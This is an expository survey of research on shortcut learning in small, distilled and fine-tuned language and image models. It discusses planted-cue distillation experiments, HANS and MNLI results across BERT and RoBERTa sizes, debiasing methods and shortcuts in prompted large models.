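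These accuracies are probably too optimistic for ordinary use. The researchers chose the weight on the layer penalties and when to stop training by checking accuracy on validation photos with random digits. Someone who doesn't know about a shortcut has no such photos. The layer-wise methods also had more to gain from this tuning, because output matching has no layer weight to adjust.

### A flip test on network traffic

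Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, ran a planted-shortcut experiment that includes an undistilled baseline. The task is to identify which of 102 web services an encrypted connection belongs to, using only the sizes, timing and directions of its packets and some summary statistics. Network operators want to do this on cheap equipment, so they need small models. The student had about 101,000 parameters and the teacher 2.3 million.

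Large language and image models have usually been pre-trained differently from small ones, so their robustness could come from pre-training instead of size. Abbasi's experiment, which is outside language and vision, avoids this confound because the teacher and students all trained on the same four weeks of traffic. The planted feature was also a separate input, so flipping it left the rest of the example unchanged. If small models rely on shortcuts in this setting too, the cause is unlikely to be specific to English sentences or photographs.

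Abbasi pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before computing the test results, which makes it harder to select a favorable outcome afterwards. Pre-registration protects the shortcut experiment less because that experiment used a week of validation data, and validation data had already informed several design decisions.

The planted feature had eight possible values. Each value stood for 12 or 13 of the services, so it narrowed down the answer without giving it away. During training it took the correct value with probability ρ and a random one otherwise. Reliance is the result of a flip test on macro-F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that gives every service equal weight. Each figure is the average of three runs:

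| Reliability ρ | Teacher | Undistilled baseline | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 50% | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| 90% | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.945 | 0.870 |

At 90% reliability, the distilled student relied on the planted feature almost twice as much as its teacher. The baseline, trained without a teacher, relied on it nearly as much as the student did. Of the 0.093 difference between student and teacher, the student's smaller size accounts for 0.082, and distillation added little or nothing (0.011). At 50% reliability, distillation contributed −0.001.

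When the feature was always right, all three models failed the flip test badly. This fits the theory that extra capacity offers little protection against a perfect shortcut. A model trained without exceptions can use the feature to rule out every service with a different value, including the correct one after a flip. Distillation reduced reliance by 0.075 here, perhaps because the teacher relied on the feature less than the baseline did.

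Abbasi had predicted that distillation would increase reliance, and tested this on the 90% and 100% settings together. On average, the distilled student relied on the feature 0.032 less than the baseline. That counts against a large harmful effect, but three runs per setting are too few to rule out a small one at 90%. The conclusion about size is also based on only one student size and one teacher size, so it doesn't show that reliance rises steadily as models shrink.

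### Overconfidence without the shortcut

In a second experiment, Abbasi removed the planted feature from the student's inputs but not from the teacher's, so the feature could affect the student only through the soft labels. Some students learned from a teacher trained with a feature that was 90% or 100% reliable, and others from a teacher trained with a feature that was random.

Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, measured across groups of predictions with similar confidence. A model that is 90% confident but right only 80% of the time has an error of 0.10. Students of shortcut-reliant teachers had an error 0.0086 higher than other students, so they were slightly more overconfident. This is probably because the shortcut feature gave the teacher extra evidence, which sharpened its soft labels, and the students copied that confidence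 without having the evidence.

The increase was small, less than one percentage point, and accuracy didn't fall. Abbasi had also expected these students to be worse at noticing traffic from unfamiliar services, but they were slightly better at it. But the result shows that a teacher's use of a feature can change how the student behaves even when that feature isn't in the student's inputs, so checking only the student's data for shortcuts can miss this effect.

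These effects depend on temperature. Abbasi distilled students from two networks that differed only in their random seed. At a temperature of 4, each student's confidence scores resembled its own teacher's slightly more than the other teacher's. At a temperature of 1, which gave the best accuracy, similar comparisons showed no such resemblance, because a teacher that is right 96% of the time produces soft labels that are almost the same as plain labels. Students trained only on the teacher's top answers also showed no such resemblance. The shortcut experiments used a temperature of 4, so their results may not apply to distillation tuned purely for accuracy.

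### Inherited invariances and biases

Soft labels might also pass on good habits, not just bad ones. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a teacher on ImageNet photos with randomly altered colors, so that it learned to rely less on color. Its student trained only on the original photos. The researchers changed the colors of test photos and counted how often each model's answer stayed the same. The teacher's answer stayed the same for 92.5% of photos, the distilled student's for 82.1%, and an undistilled baseline's for 71.3%.

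The student distilled from an ordinary teacher scored 74.0%. Distillation in general therefore accounts for about 3 of the 11 points gained, and the remaining 8 depend on a teacher that ignores color. In another control, a student trained on soft labels made by adding noise to the true labels improved only marginally.

The same thing happened with backgrounds. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on handwritten digits with plain, colored and photographic backgrounds, and gave students of the same size only the plain ones. On colored backgrounds, the baseline got 72.9% of digits right and the student that matched soft labels got 91.8%. The transfer set had no colored backgrounds for these students to confuse with the label. In the bird experiment, students with excellent teachers failed because the transfer images included a digit that perfectly predicted the teacher's answer. A robust teacher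 may therefore help with a feature that is absent from the transfer set but not with one that predicts the label there.

Copying a teacher more closely can also lower a student's accuracy. Image networks often recognize objects by texture instead of shape, which fails when a cat is shown with an elephant's skin. Ojha and colleagues used a teacher that based 81% of its decisions on shape when the two conflicted, compared with 21% for the baseline student. Distillation raised the student's figure to 26% with a small weight on the soft labels and to 50% with a large weight. But the large weight also reduced the student's ordinary accuracy from 70.0% to 61.5%, close to the teacher's 60.2%.

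Distillation also transferred weaknesses. Images altered to fool the teacher fooled the distilled student 52% of the time, compared with 44% for the baseline. In another experiment, a network trained alone to classify faces by gender did about equally well on all seven racial groups in its data. A teacher that had seen no training images of one group did worse on that group. Distillation from this teacher improved the student's overall accuracy but helped that group less, even though the student's own training set contained more images of it than of any other. Teacher and student had the same architecture, so a difference in size can't explain the result. The student inherited a bias but not quite a shortcut, because the teacher's weakness came from missing data rather than a misleading feature.

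Most of these effects disappeared or shrank when a transformer taught a convolutional network, the older type of image model. A vision transformer with a strong preference for shape left its student at 20%, no better than the baseline. Many practical pipelines also combine different architectures, so the student may not gain the teacher's robustness.

### Shortcuts the teacher never used

In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues tested more combinations of teacher and transfer set. They define a model's mechanism by the features its answers depend on. To identify it, they change one feature while holding the others fixed and check whether the answer changes. Two models have the same mechanism if they are insensitive to the same changes, even if they work differently internally.

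Wu and colleagues used an image dataset with three features that could each reveal the label: an ordinary photograph of an object, a picture of a piece of clothing joined to the photograph and chosen to match its class, and a box of scrambled pixels whose position depended on the class. They used every combination of these features for training the teacher, for distillation and for testing. Teacher and student were both ResNet18s, and the student was trained only to match the teacher's outputs, without true labels. Since the two models had equal capacity, any difference between them had to come from the data or the training.

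When the box was present for both models, the student learned to use it with nearly 100% accuracy and neglected the photograph. The teacher had done the same, so the student may have inherited the shortcut or simply learned an easy feature. Pairing a teacher that has learned to use only the box with a transfer set that contains both the box and the clothing separates the two explanations. The teacher labels the images correctly by using the box, and the student can learn to reproduce those labels from the clothing. Wu and colleagues found that students did learn the clothing feature this way, so a student can acquire a shortcut that its teacher doesn't have.

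They also tested how often a shortcut has to fail before a student learns the hard task. The inputs were strings of zeros and ones. In the hard task, some bits indicated which part of the string mattered, and the label was whether that part contained an odd number of ones. The shortcut was a simpler calculation on two other bits. When the shortcut was right for every example in the transfer set, students never learned the hard task, even though it was the only task their teacher had learned. When the shortcut failed on some examples, students did learn the hard task, but they took longer when there were fewer of these examples. This held for a simple network and for a small transformer, and it agrees with the theory that the examples where the shortcut fails determine how fast the real feature grows.

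Stricter forms of matching helped somewhat. In Jacobian matching, the student copies both the teacher's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in each part of the input. This sped up learning of the hard task on the bit strings, provided there were exceptions to the shortcut, but had only subtle effects on the images. Contrastive distillation makes the teacher's and student's internal representations of the same image more alike than those of different images. It strongly reduced use of the box when only one of the models had trained with the box. It also lowered accuracy by around 40%, though longer training might have closed that gap.

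### Memorized associations in soft labels

Soft labels can teach a student about a digit that is missing from the transfer set, as in Hinton and colleagues' experiment. They can also pass on individual examples that the teacher has memorized. In *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data*, Behrens trained teachers on inputs with random labels, which the teachers could only memorize because there was no rule to learn. Students trained on the teacher's outputs for some of these inputs did better than chance on other memorized inputs they had not seen. Behrens calls the patterns behind this "neural mnemonics", spurious but learnable regularities that pass from one model to another.

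Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, explain how this is possible in a linear model. With 1,600 inputs per example, the model has 1,600 weights and can memorize random two-way labels for about 3,100 examples. If a teacher memorizes 2,000, a student that gets its exact logits for 1,600 of them can recover all the weights, as in Phuong and Lampert's result, and use them to compute the labels of the other 400. Plain labels for the 1,600 would give the student no information about those 400.

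The effect also occurred in a language model. Behrens and Zdeborová had GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, memorize 6,000 strings of random numbers, each assigned to one of 1,000 classes. Students with the same architecture trained on soft labels for a part of them:

| Share of strings the student saw | Accuracy on the strings it did not see |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |
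| Chance | 0.1% |

These students were trained at a temperature of 20, and much of the information in the soft labels was in the small probabilities assigned to wrong classes. In experiments with simpler networks, deleting the smallest probabilities from the soft labels made students worse on the unseen examples. A student that receives only the teacher's few most likely answers might therefore inherit less.

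A high temperature can keep a student from learning a rule that its teacher missed. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They stopped training some teachers after they had memorized their examples but before they had learned the rule. At a temperature of 10, students copied such a teacher so closely that they also failed to learn the rule, even after training five times as long as the teacher had. At 0.1, where soft labels are almost the same as plain labels, students with enough examples learned the rule and outperformed the teacher. A teacher that relies on a shortcut could hold back its student in a similar way.

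None of these experiments involves a shortcut in the usual sense, since a shortcut applies to many examples and a memorized association applies to only one. The teacher and student were also mostly the same size, and a much smaller student might lack the capacity to store so much detail. Still, the results show that inspecting a transfer set for suspicious features isn't enough to rule out inheritance from the teacher.

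### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

Planted features are usually much easier to detect than natural ones. A planted digit always appears in the same corner, while the water behind a bird can be blue, brown or half hidden by reeds. This difference affects the results because networks favor features that are easy to extract. In medical images, *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that the most easily identified planted shortcuts in a teacher's training data did the most harm. The drop from 91.9% to 24.0% in the bird experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a student would lose because of a natural background.

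Natural shortcuts also tend to have exceptions. The word-overlap shortcut in MNLI is right about 89% of the time, and the background shortcut in Waterbirds about 95%. Abbasi's setting with 90% reliability is closer to these cases than any experiment in which the feature never fails, and in that setting the distilled student and the baseline behaved almost alike. But other properties of a shortcut matter too, and apart from its reliability, a planted input with eight values has little in common with word overlap.

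An experimenter can also change a planted feature without changing the features that should determine the answer, whereas it is hard to reduce the word overlap between two sentences without changing their grammar or meaning. Word overlap and a bird's habitat are also legitimate evidence, up to a point. A birdwatcher who sees a distant shape on a lake is right to think of a duck before a woodpecker. A model should ignore a planted digit entirely, but some reliance on a natural feature may be correct, so a test that counts every use of it as an error could penalize reasonable judgments.

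The teachers' training data also differs. The teachers in the bird experiment ignored the digits because they had not been trained on photos where digits matched birds. A teacher fine-tuned on MNLI has learned from the same skewed sentence pairs as its student, and its pre-training data may have contained similar patterns. Its soft labels could therefore favor the shortcut on the examples where a teacher trained without the shortcut would have corrected the student.

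## Fine-tuned language models of different sizes on shortcut tests

Word overlap and negation, which are shortcuts already present in MNLI, provide a more realistic test of model size than a planted digit. Researchers fine-tune pretrained models of several sizes on MNLI and compare their scores on HANS, where word overlap points to the wrong label in half the examples. The models here were trained without a teacher, so the results show the effect of size rather than distillation. Most of the models date from 2018 to 2020, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

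### The smallest BERT

Sanh and colleagues fine-tuned TinyBERT, with about 4 million parameters, and BERT-base, with 110 million, on the same MNLI data. Their scores, averaged over six runs (in percent), were:

| Test | TinyBERT | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 66.9 | 84.5 |
| MNLI, hard subset | 46.7 | 77.0 |
| HANS, heuristic right | 99.8 | 98.1 |
| HANS, heuristic wrong | 0.44 | 26.7 |

TinyBERT predicted "entailment" for almost every example in HANS. It correctly classified only about 66 of the 15,000 examples where the heuristic gives the wrong label. BERT-base also usually followed the heuristic, but less often than TinyBERT.

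TinyBERT is worse than BERT-base at the task in general, so it should be expected to score lower on a difficult test. Comparing how far each model beats guessing on ordinary and hard examples roughly corrects for this. The hard examples are those that a classifier can't get right from the hypothesis alone, and guessing scores 33% on both sets. TinyBERT beats guessing by 34 points on ordinary MNLI examples and by 13 on hard ones, so it keeps about 40% of its advantage over guessing, while BERT-base keeps 85%.

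Sanh and colleagues also sorted 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was confident and wrong. It wrongly predicted contradiction for 46% of the examples, and nearly all of these (43% of the 1,000) had a negation word in the hypothesis. That is far more than chance would produce, since only about 16% of MNLI's training hypotheses contain such a word, judging by the counts in Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. TinyBERT wrongly predicted entailment for another 51%, and in most of these (43% of the 1,000) the two sentences shared at least five words. This overlap is weaker evidence, because long sentences often share five words anyway, and Sanh and colleagues didn't sort BERT-base's errors for comparison.

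Sanh and colleagues also planted a cue by putting a digit in front of the hypothesis in 20,000 training examples (0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral). When the digit was right 90% of the time, TinyBERT's test accuracy fell to 0%. The test digits must nearly always have indicated a wrong label. Sanh and colleagues describe them as random, but a model that followed random digits would still score about 33%. BERT-base's accuracy also dropped as the digit became more reliable in training.

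### What the HEUR score measures

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) tested more sizes, using the 10,000 HANS examples that target general word overlap. They also tested RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was trained on about ten times as much text. Their HEUR score is accuracy on examples where the heuristic is right minus accuracy on examples where it is wrong, so a high score means the model relies heavily on the heuristic. The table gives the median of six runs after one epoch (a full pass through the training data) and after six epochs. The last column is the mean of the two HANS columns.

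| Model | Parameters | MNLI | Heuristic right | Heuristic wrong | HEUR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4M | 64.0 → 68.6 | 99.9 → 97.6 | 0.2 → 2.7 | 99.7 → 94.9 | 50 → 50 |
| BERT-mini | 11M | 71.8 → 76.0 | 95.1 → 63.7 | 3.8 → 35.3 | 91.3 → 28.4 | 49 → 50 |
| BERT-medium | 41M | 79.0 → 81.0 | 84.6 → 70.8 | 13.4 → 33.7 | 71.2 → 37.1 | 49 → 52 |
| BERT-base | 110M | 83.8 → 84.5 | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 | 93.7 → 18.5 | 50 → 53 |
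| BERT-large | 340M | 84.9 → 85.8 | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 | 63.5 → 14.6 | 59 → 75 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125M | 85.9 → 87.1 | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 | 89.7 → 21.2 | 55 → 87 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 87.8 → 89.3 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 | 18.4 → 4.2 | 91 → 96 |

Bandel and colleagues conclude that larger models rely on word overlap much less, and that longer training leads models to abandon it. BERT-base's HEUR fell sharply, from 93.7 to 18.5, but its accuracy fell by 35 points where the heuristic is right, almost as much as it rose where the heuristic is wrong. Its average accuracy was still only 53%, compared with 50% for chance.

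HEUR can't detect this, because the two halves of the test are equal in size. If s is the percentage of examples to which a model answers "entailment", then

HEUR = 2s − 100

whether or not those answers are correct. BERT-base answered "entailment" to 97% of the examples after one epoch and to 59% after six. It became less willing to give that answer, but hardly better at knowing when to give it. BERT-mini's HEUR of 28.4 looks better than BERT-medium's 37.1 for the same reason, even though BERT-mini was no better than a coin flip. A spurious gap computed from the two halves of HANS has the same flaw.

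Larger models still score higher on average, but the improvement isn't gradual. After six epochs, the four smaller BERTs all score between 50% and 53%, while BERT-large reaches 75%. RoBERTa-large is nearly perfect.

Bandel and colleagues found a steadier effect of size in reading comprehension. They wrote 365 questions that reuse many words from a passage, but the passage doesn't answer about half of them. A model that relies on word overlap will treat them all as answerable. The researchers tested three sizes of ELECTRA, another pretrained model. After one epoch, all three were right on about 90% of the answerable questions, while accuracy on the unanswerable ones rose from 31% for the small model to 54% for the base model and 71% for the large one. A mere shift toward answering "unanswerable" can't explain this rise, because it would have lowered accuracy on the answerable questions. However,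 accuracy on ordinary questions also rose, from 72% to 90%, so the larger models were better at reading comprehension in general.

### Paraphrases and rare counterexamples

The advantage of size mostly disappears in paraphrase detection. Models are usually trained on question pairs from the website Quora, in which two questions with the same words usually mean the same thing. The PAWS test set includes pairs that share their words but differ in meaning, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" After six epochs, RoBERTa-base had a HEUR of 68.2 and RoBERTa-large 70.9. They correctly classified 22% and 24% of the non-paraphrases, but the test has only about 490 of these, so the difference is well within sampling error. ELECTRA-large was only slightly better than ELECTRA-base (51.7 against 54.4), and both did clearly better than ELECTRA-small (81.0).

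Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, argue that pretrained models overcome a shortcut by learning from the few training examples that contradict it. In MNLI they found 727 pairs where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it. (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted 261, presumably because they matched words more strictly.) Tu and colleagues then removed non-entailment examples from the training set, starting with those that had the most overlap. HANS accuracy fell for every model, and after they had removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were close to guessing. Removing the same number of random examples didn't cause a comparable drop. Pretraining therefore helped the models learn from exceptions, but didn't protect them from the shortcut by itself.

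The exceptions also take longer to learn. BERT-base's accuracy on ordinary validation examples stopped improving around the fifth epoch, but its accuracy on high-overlap exceptions kept improving until about the tenth. This fits the theoretical result that models learn the real feature slowly when cases that conflict with the shortcut are rare.

The Quora data contain only 247 exceptions like those in PAWS, and these are harder to learn from than those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS examples, all of them quickly reached 100% accuracy. With nearly 12,000 PAWS examples, they struggled to reach 90%. PAWS sentences are about twice as long as those in HANS, and small changes in word order can reverse their meaning. A larger model may therefore need fewer exceptions to learn a simple pattern, but the Quora data may still contain too few for it to learn a difficult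 one.

Bandel and colleagues looked for the origin of this ability in pretraining. They took 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles and used three versions of GPT-2 to rank them by probability. They then measured BERT's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts the words of a text, on the most and least probable fifths. BERT-large's perplexity was only 4% lower than BERT-base's on the probable sentences (2.4 against 2.5), but 15% lower on the improbable ones (9.5 against 11.2). For RoBERTa, the reductions were 8% and 33%. The larger models were thus better at predicting unusual text even before fine-tuning.

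This evidence is suggestive at best. Part of the contrast comes from measuring perplexity rather than its logarithm, which is closer to what the models minimize in training. On the logarithmic scale, BERT-large's improvements are only about 5% and 7%. The pattern is also absent between BERT-tiny and BERT-mini, where perplexity fell by almost 60% on both kinds of sentence. And the experiment doesn't test whether skill with improbable sentences helps a model learn from exceptions in MNLI.

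### Pretraining and architecture

Tu and colleagues also trained BERT-base on MNLI without pretraining. It scored 67.9% on MNLI and 49.9% on HANS, about the same as the pretrained TinyBERT, which is 25 times smaller. Without pretraining, BERT-base's extra parameters did not make it more robust.

Architecture matters as well. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned ten models with two training programs, a standard one and their own. The HANS scores are averages over both halves, so 50% is chance:

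| Model | Parameters | MNLI, own program | HANS, standard program | HANS, own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4M | 67.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3M | 76.3 | 51.0 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29.1M | 78.4 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7M | 80.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110M | 84.0 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340M | 86.5 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 11M | 84.2 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
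| ALBERT-large | 17M | 85.5 | 70.6 | 70.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125M | 87.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 90.0 | 80.0 | 82.1 |

ALBERT-base and BERT-mini both have about 11 million parameters, but ALBERT-base scores 69% and BERT-mini 52%. ALBERT-base uses the same weights in every layer, so it has as many layers as BERT-base with a tenth of the parameters. It uses less memory than BERT-base but about as much computation. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a small model will use this shortcut.

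RoBERTa-base also matches or beats BERT-large with just over a third of the parameters, probably because it was pretrained on more text. For someone choosing a small model, better pretraining may help as much as tripling the size.

### Weaker overall ability

In Bhargava and colleagues' results, every model with an MNLI accuracy of 80% or less scores near chance on HANS, and every model at 84% or more can score well above it. Size might therefore matter only because small models are worse at language. A model that can't reliably tell subject from object is like the small model in the two-cue example, which did best by following the shortcut.

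A low score on HANS doesn't show whether a model lacks the necessary grammar or has it and still uses the shortcut. Either model would fail in use, but more counterexamples might help the one that has the grammar, while the one that lacks it needs better pretraining or more capacity.

Comparing models with the same ordinary accuracy is one way to separate overall ability from shortcut use. In Bandel and colleagues' results, RoBERTa-base after one epoch and BERT-large after six both score about 86% on MNLI, but RoBERTa-base gets 10% of the conflicting HANS cases right and BERT-large gets 68%. Ordinary accuracy therefore doesn't determine HANS accuracy, although these two models also differ in pretraining and in how long they trained. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) notes that an earlier comparison of models across several such tests controlled for neither ordinary accuracy nor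 size.

### Training time and luck

The length of fine-tuning can matter as much as size. RoBERTa-large got 81% of the conflicting cases right after one epoch, while RoBERTa-base got 10%. After six epochs the scores were 92% and 77%. Much of the initial gap therefore came from the larger model learning faster. TinyBERT improved only from 0.2% to 2.7%.

Most studies stop fine-tuning early. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) fine-tunes BERT-base for three epochs to match earlier work, but notes that training for more than ten significantly improves HANS scores. MNLI accuracy barely changes during the extra epochs, so a developer who watches only ordinary validation accuracy has no reason to keep training.

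Chance also has a large effect on these scores. The 100 BERT-base runs by McCoy and colleagues differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Accuracy on conflicting word-overlap cases ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. If two models vary this much and a study averages six runs of each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 7 points, so only large differences are convincing. The 26-point gap between TinyBERT and BERT-base in Sanh and colleagues' experiment is convincing because it is large and their BERT-base runs varied by only about 6 points.

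All 100 runs did badly on some types of sentence. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't entail "The senators helped the managers", but even the best run got only 4% of such passives right. The runs varied most on types of sentence that BERT-base had partly learned to handle.

Published scores for BERT-base are hard to compare because they vary with training length, training code and chance. Bhargava and colleagues found scores from 50.0% to 62.5% in earlier studies and got 69% themselves, averaged over 16 runs. *DBR*, a 2025 study of a debiasing method, reports 62.4% for ordinary BERT-base and 68.6% for the best debiased version. That gain is smaller than the range of published scores for BERT-base without debiasing.

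### Does HANS overstate the problem?

HANS sentences are unusual. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) compared it with ordinary MNLI validation examples in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. On the non-entailment examples, where overlap is misleading, accuracy was:

| Model | HANS | High-overlap MNLI examples |
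|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

By this measure, RoBERTa-large hardly has a problem. Joshi and colleagues argue that low HANS scores don't come from word overlap alone, because HANS also tests grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably".

But the MNLI examples may be too easy. A second shortcut, based on negation, handles about half of the exceptions in MNLI's training set. The 80% threshold also allows pairs in which a single new word reveals the answer. In one MNLI pair, the premise is that conservatives concede the need for some safety net, and the hypothesis replaces "Conservatives" with "Democrats". TinyBERT labels this entailment, but a somewhat better model could get it right just by detecting the new word. That would not work on HANS, where the hypothesis contains no new words.

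The two tests are best treated as measures of different risks. BERT-base can handle most exceptions of the kind it saw in training, but not those that depend on less familiar grammar. If a company's texts resemble MNLI, the model will fail less often on them than it does on HANS. Even on the easier examples, though, BERT-base's error rate is 17.5%, nearly three times RoBERTa-large's 6.4%. The models differ in both size and pretraining, so this comparison can't show which is responsible for the gap.

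A model with a good HANS score can also still rely on word overlap. Bhargava and colleagues took training examples on which a model had low confidence and inserted random characters into 30% of the content words. This should have made the sentences look less alike, but BERT-base's accuracy rose by 18 points on entailment examples and fell by 29 on contradictions, which suggests that it defaulted to "entailment" when unsure. RoBERTa-base, which does much better on HANS, showed the same pattern, with a 12-point rise on entailment examples and an 8-point fall on contradictions.

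### Debiasing with a small model's mistakes

If a tiny model learns little except shortcuts, its mistakes show where the shortcuts fail. Sanh and colleagues used this to train a more robust BERT-base without having to name any shortcut in advance. They first fine-tuned TinyBERT and froze it. They then trained BERT-base as part of a product of experts, which adds the two models' logits for each class j:

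eⱼ = wⱼ + mⱼ

Here w is TinyBERT's logit and m is BERT-base's. Adding the logits amounts to multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. The loss is the cross-entropy of the combined prediction, but training updates only BERT-base's weights. After training, BERT-base makes predictions alone.

Suppose TinyBERT gives entailment a probability of 90% and the other two labels 5% each, while BERT-base still gives all three labels equal probability. The combined prediction is then the same as TinyBERT's. The size of the gradient for the correct label's logit is 1 minus that label's combined probability. If entailment is correct, the gradient is 0.10, so BERT-base learns little from an example that TinyBERT already gets right. If neutral is correct, it is 0.95. In ordinary training it would be 0.67 in both cases. The method thus gives more weight to examples that TinyBERT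 gets wrong, somewhat like upweighting a minority group, but without group labels. It is also the reverse of distillation, since BERT-base learns to correct TinyBERT instead of imitating it.

Accuracy on HANS's conflicting cases rose from 26.7% to 56.4%, but it fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the other half and from 84.5% to 81.4% on MNLI. Average HANS accuracy improved by only about 6 points, from 62.4% to 68.8%. Adding the ordinary loss made all three changes smaller, with accuracy of 41.4% on the conflicting cases, 94.5% on the others and 83.3% on MNLI.

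The method works only if the helper model is weak enough. When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a 41-million-parameter BERT as the helper, the main model got 97% of the conflicting cases right, but only 3% of the other half and 28% of MNLI. The larger helper had learned much of the real task, so correcting for its predictions removed useful knowledge along with the shortcuts.

Debiasing of this kind doesn't remove information about the shortcut from a model's representations. Mendelson and Belinkov trained a simple classifier to judge, from a model's internal representation of a sentence pair, whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The classifier was right 88.8% of the time for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT and 93.6% of the time for a BERT debiased with a related method, which gives less weight to examples TinyBERT gets right. The debiased model had also improved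 from 39% to 75% on conflicting overlap cases. Joshi and colleagues explain that these results need not conflict, because overlap is relevant to entailment, and replacing one of the shared words usually changes the label. A good model therefore has to detect overlap without treating it as sufficient for entailment.

### Tests since 2023

Later studies make it harder to rank models by a single shortcut. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested more than 20 models of different sizes and found that scaling alone did not make them adequately robust. They also found that some standard tests give little information about robustness.

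Researchers still often test BERT-base and RoBERTa-base for shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose possible shortcuts as short pieces of code, such as a check for negation in the hypothesis. They then edited examples to remove each feature without changing the correct label, and measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. BERT-base relied on nine of the ten features they tested in MNLI, and RoBERTa-base relied on six. On HANS, BERT-base scored 52.4% and RoBERTa-base scored 74.5%, averaged over three runs.

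The order reversed on CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity, where mentions of groups such as religious or racial minorities are correlated with the toxic label. BERT-base had a worst-group accuracy of 59.0% and RoBERTa-base had 55.7%. RoBERTa's better pretraining apparently didn't help with this correlation, although it did help with word overlap.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) uses a different test, which removes all the nouns from both sentences. People often can't judge what is left, so a model that still does well is probably using other cues. The measure is the share of above-chance performance that survives:

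R = 100 · (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (ordinary accuracy − chance)

A fine-tuned RoBERTa-base kept 72% on MNLI. On ANLI, whose examples were written to fool models, RoBERTa-large kept 24%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also fine-tuned a newer small model, ModernBERT-base, and tested much larger prompted models. They found the same contrast between the two datasets in every system that answers without reasoning first, regardless of size.

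This is consistent with the effect of size on HANS. Without nouns, a model has only the remaining cues, so the test measures whether it can use a shortcut when little else is available. HANS keeps the full sentences, so a model that has learned enough grammar can use it to override the shortcut.

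## Shortcuts in large general language models

Someone who needs an NLI system can give each sentence pair to a large general model with a written instruction (a prompt) instead of fine-tuning a small model. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 82% of HANS right this way. BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI in the same study, got 52%. Ravuru and Srivastava found in 2026 that it still gets only 9.5% of the conflicting word-overlap cases right.

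BERT-base and GPT-4o differ in how they learned the task as well as in size, so size alone may not explain why the smaller model appears to rely on shortcuts much more in these scores. BERT-base had just trained on hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs in which word overlap usually meant entailment, while GPT-4o answered from what it had learned elsewhere.

### Learning from a dataset and from a prompt

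Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a statistical link that holds across the training set becomes part of the model and affects its later answers. Prompting doesn't change the weights. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the case to judge, while a few-shot prompt adds a few solved examples for the model to follow, which researchers call in-context learning. If the model picks up a shortcut from those examples, the shortcut doesn't carry over to prompts without them.

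Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, call shortcuts of this kind "acquired". They call the others "instinctive", meaning that the model brings them from pretraining or from instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as requests. In one example they cite, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet. It scored at least 50% when the shift was 1, 3 or 13 places, the three most common choices, and below 3% for every other shift. A model that had learned the general procedure should do about equally well on every shift.

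A prompted model may also have been trained on the task's data. FlanV2, a collection for instruction tuning, includes NLI examples, and HANS has been public since 2019. Outsiders usually can't check what a commercial model was trained on.

Short prompts have their own weakness, because they often contain no exceptions to a shortcut. The overlap heuristic fails for about one in nine MNLI training pairs with complete word overlap, so a prompt with five such pairs chosen at random would contain no exception more than half the time.

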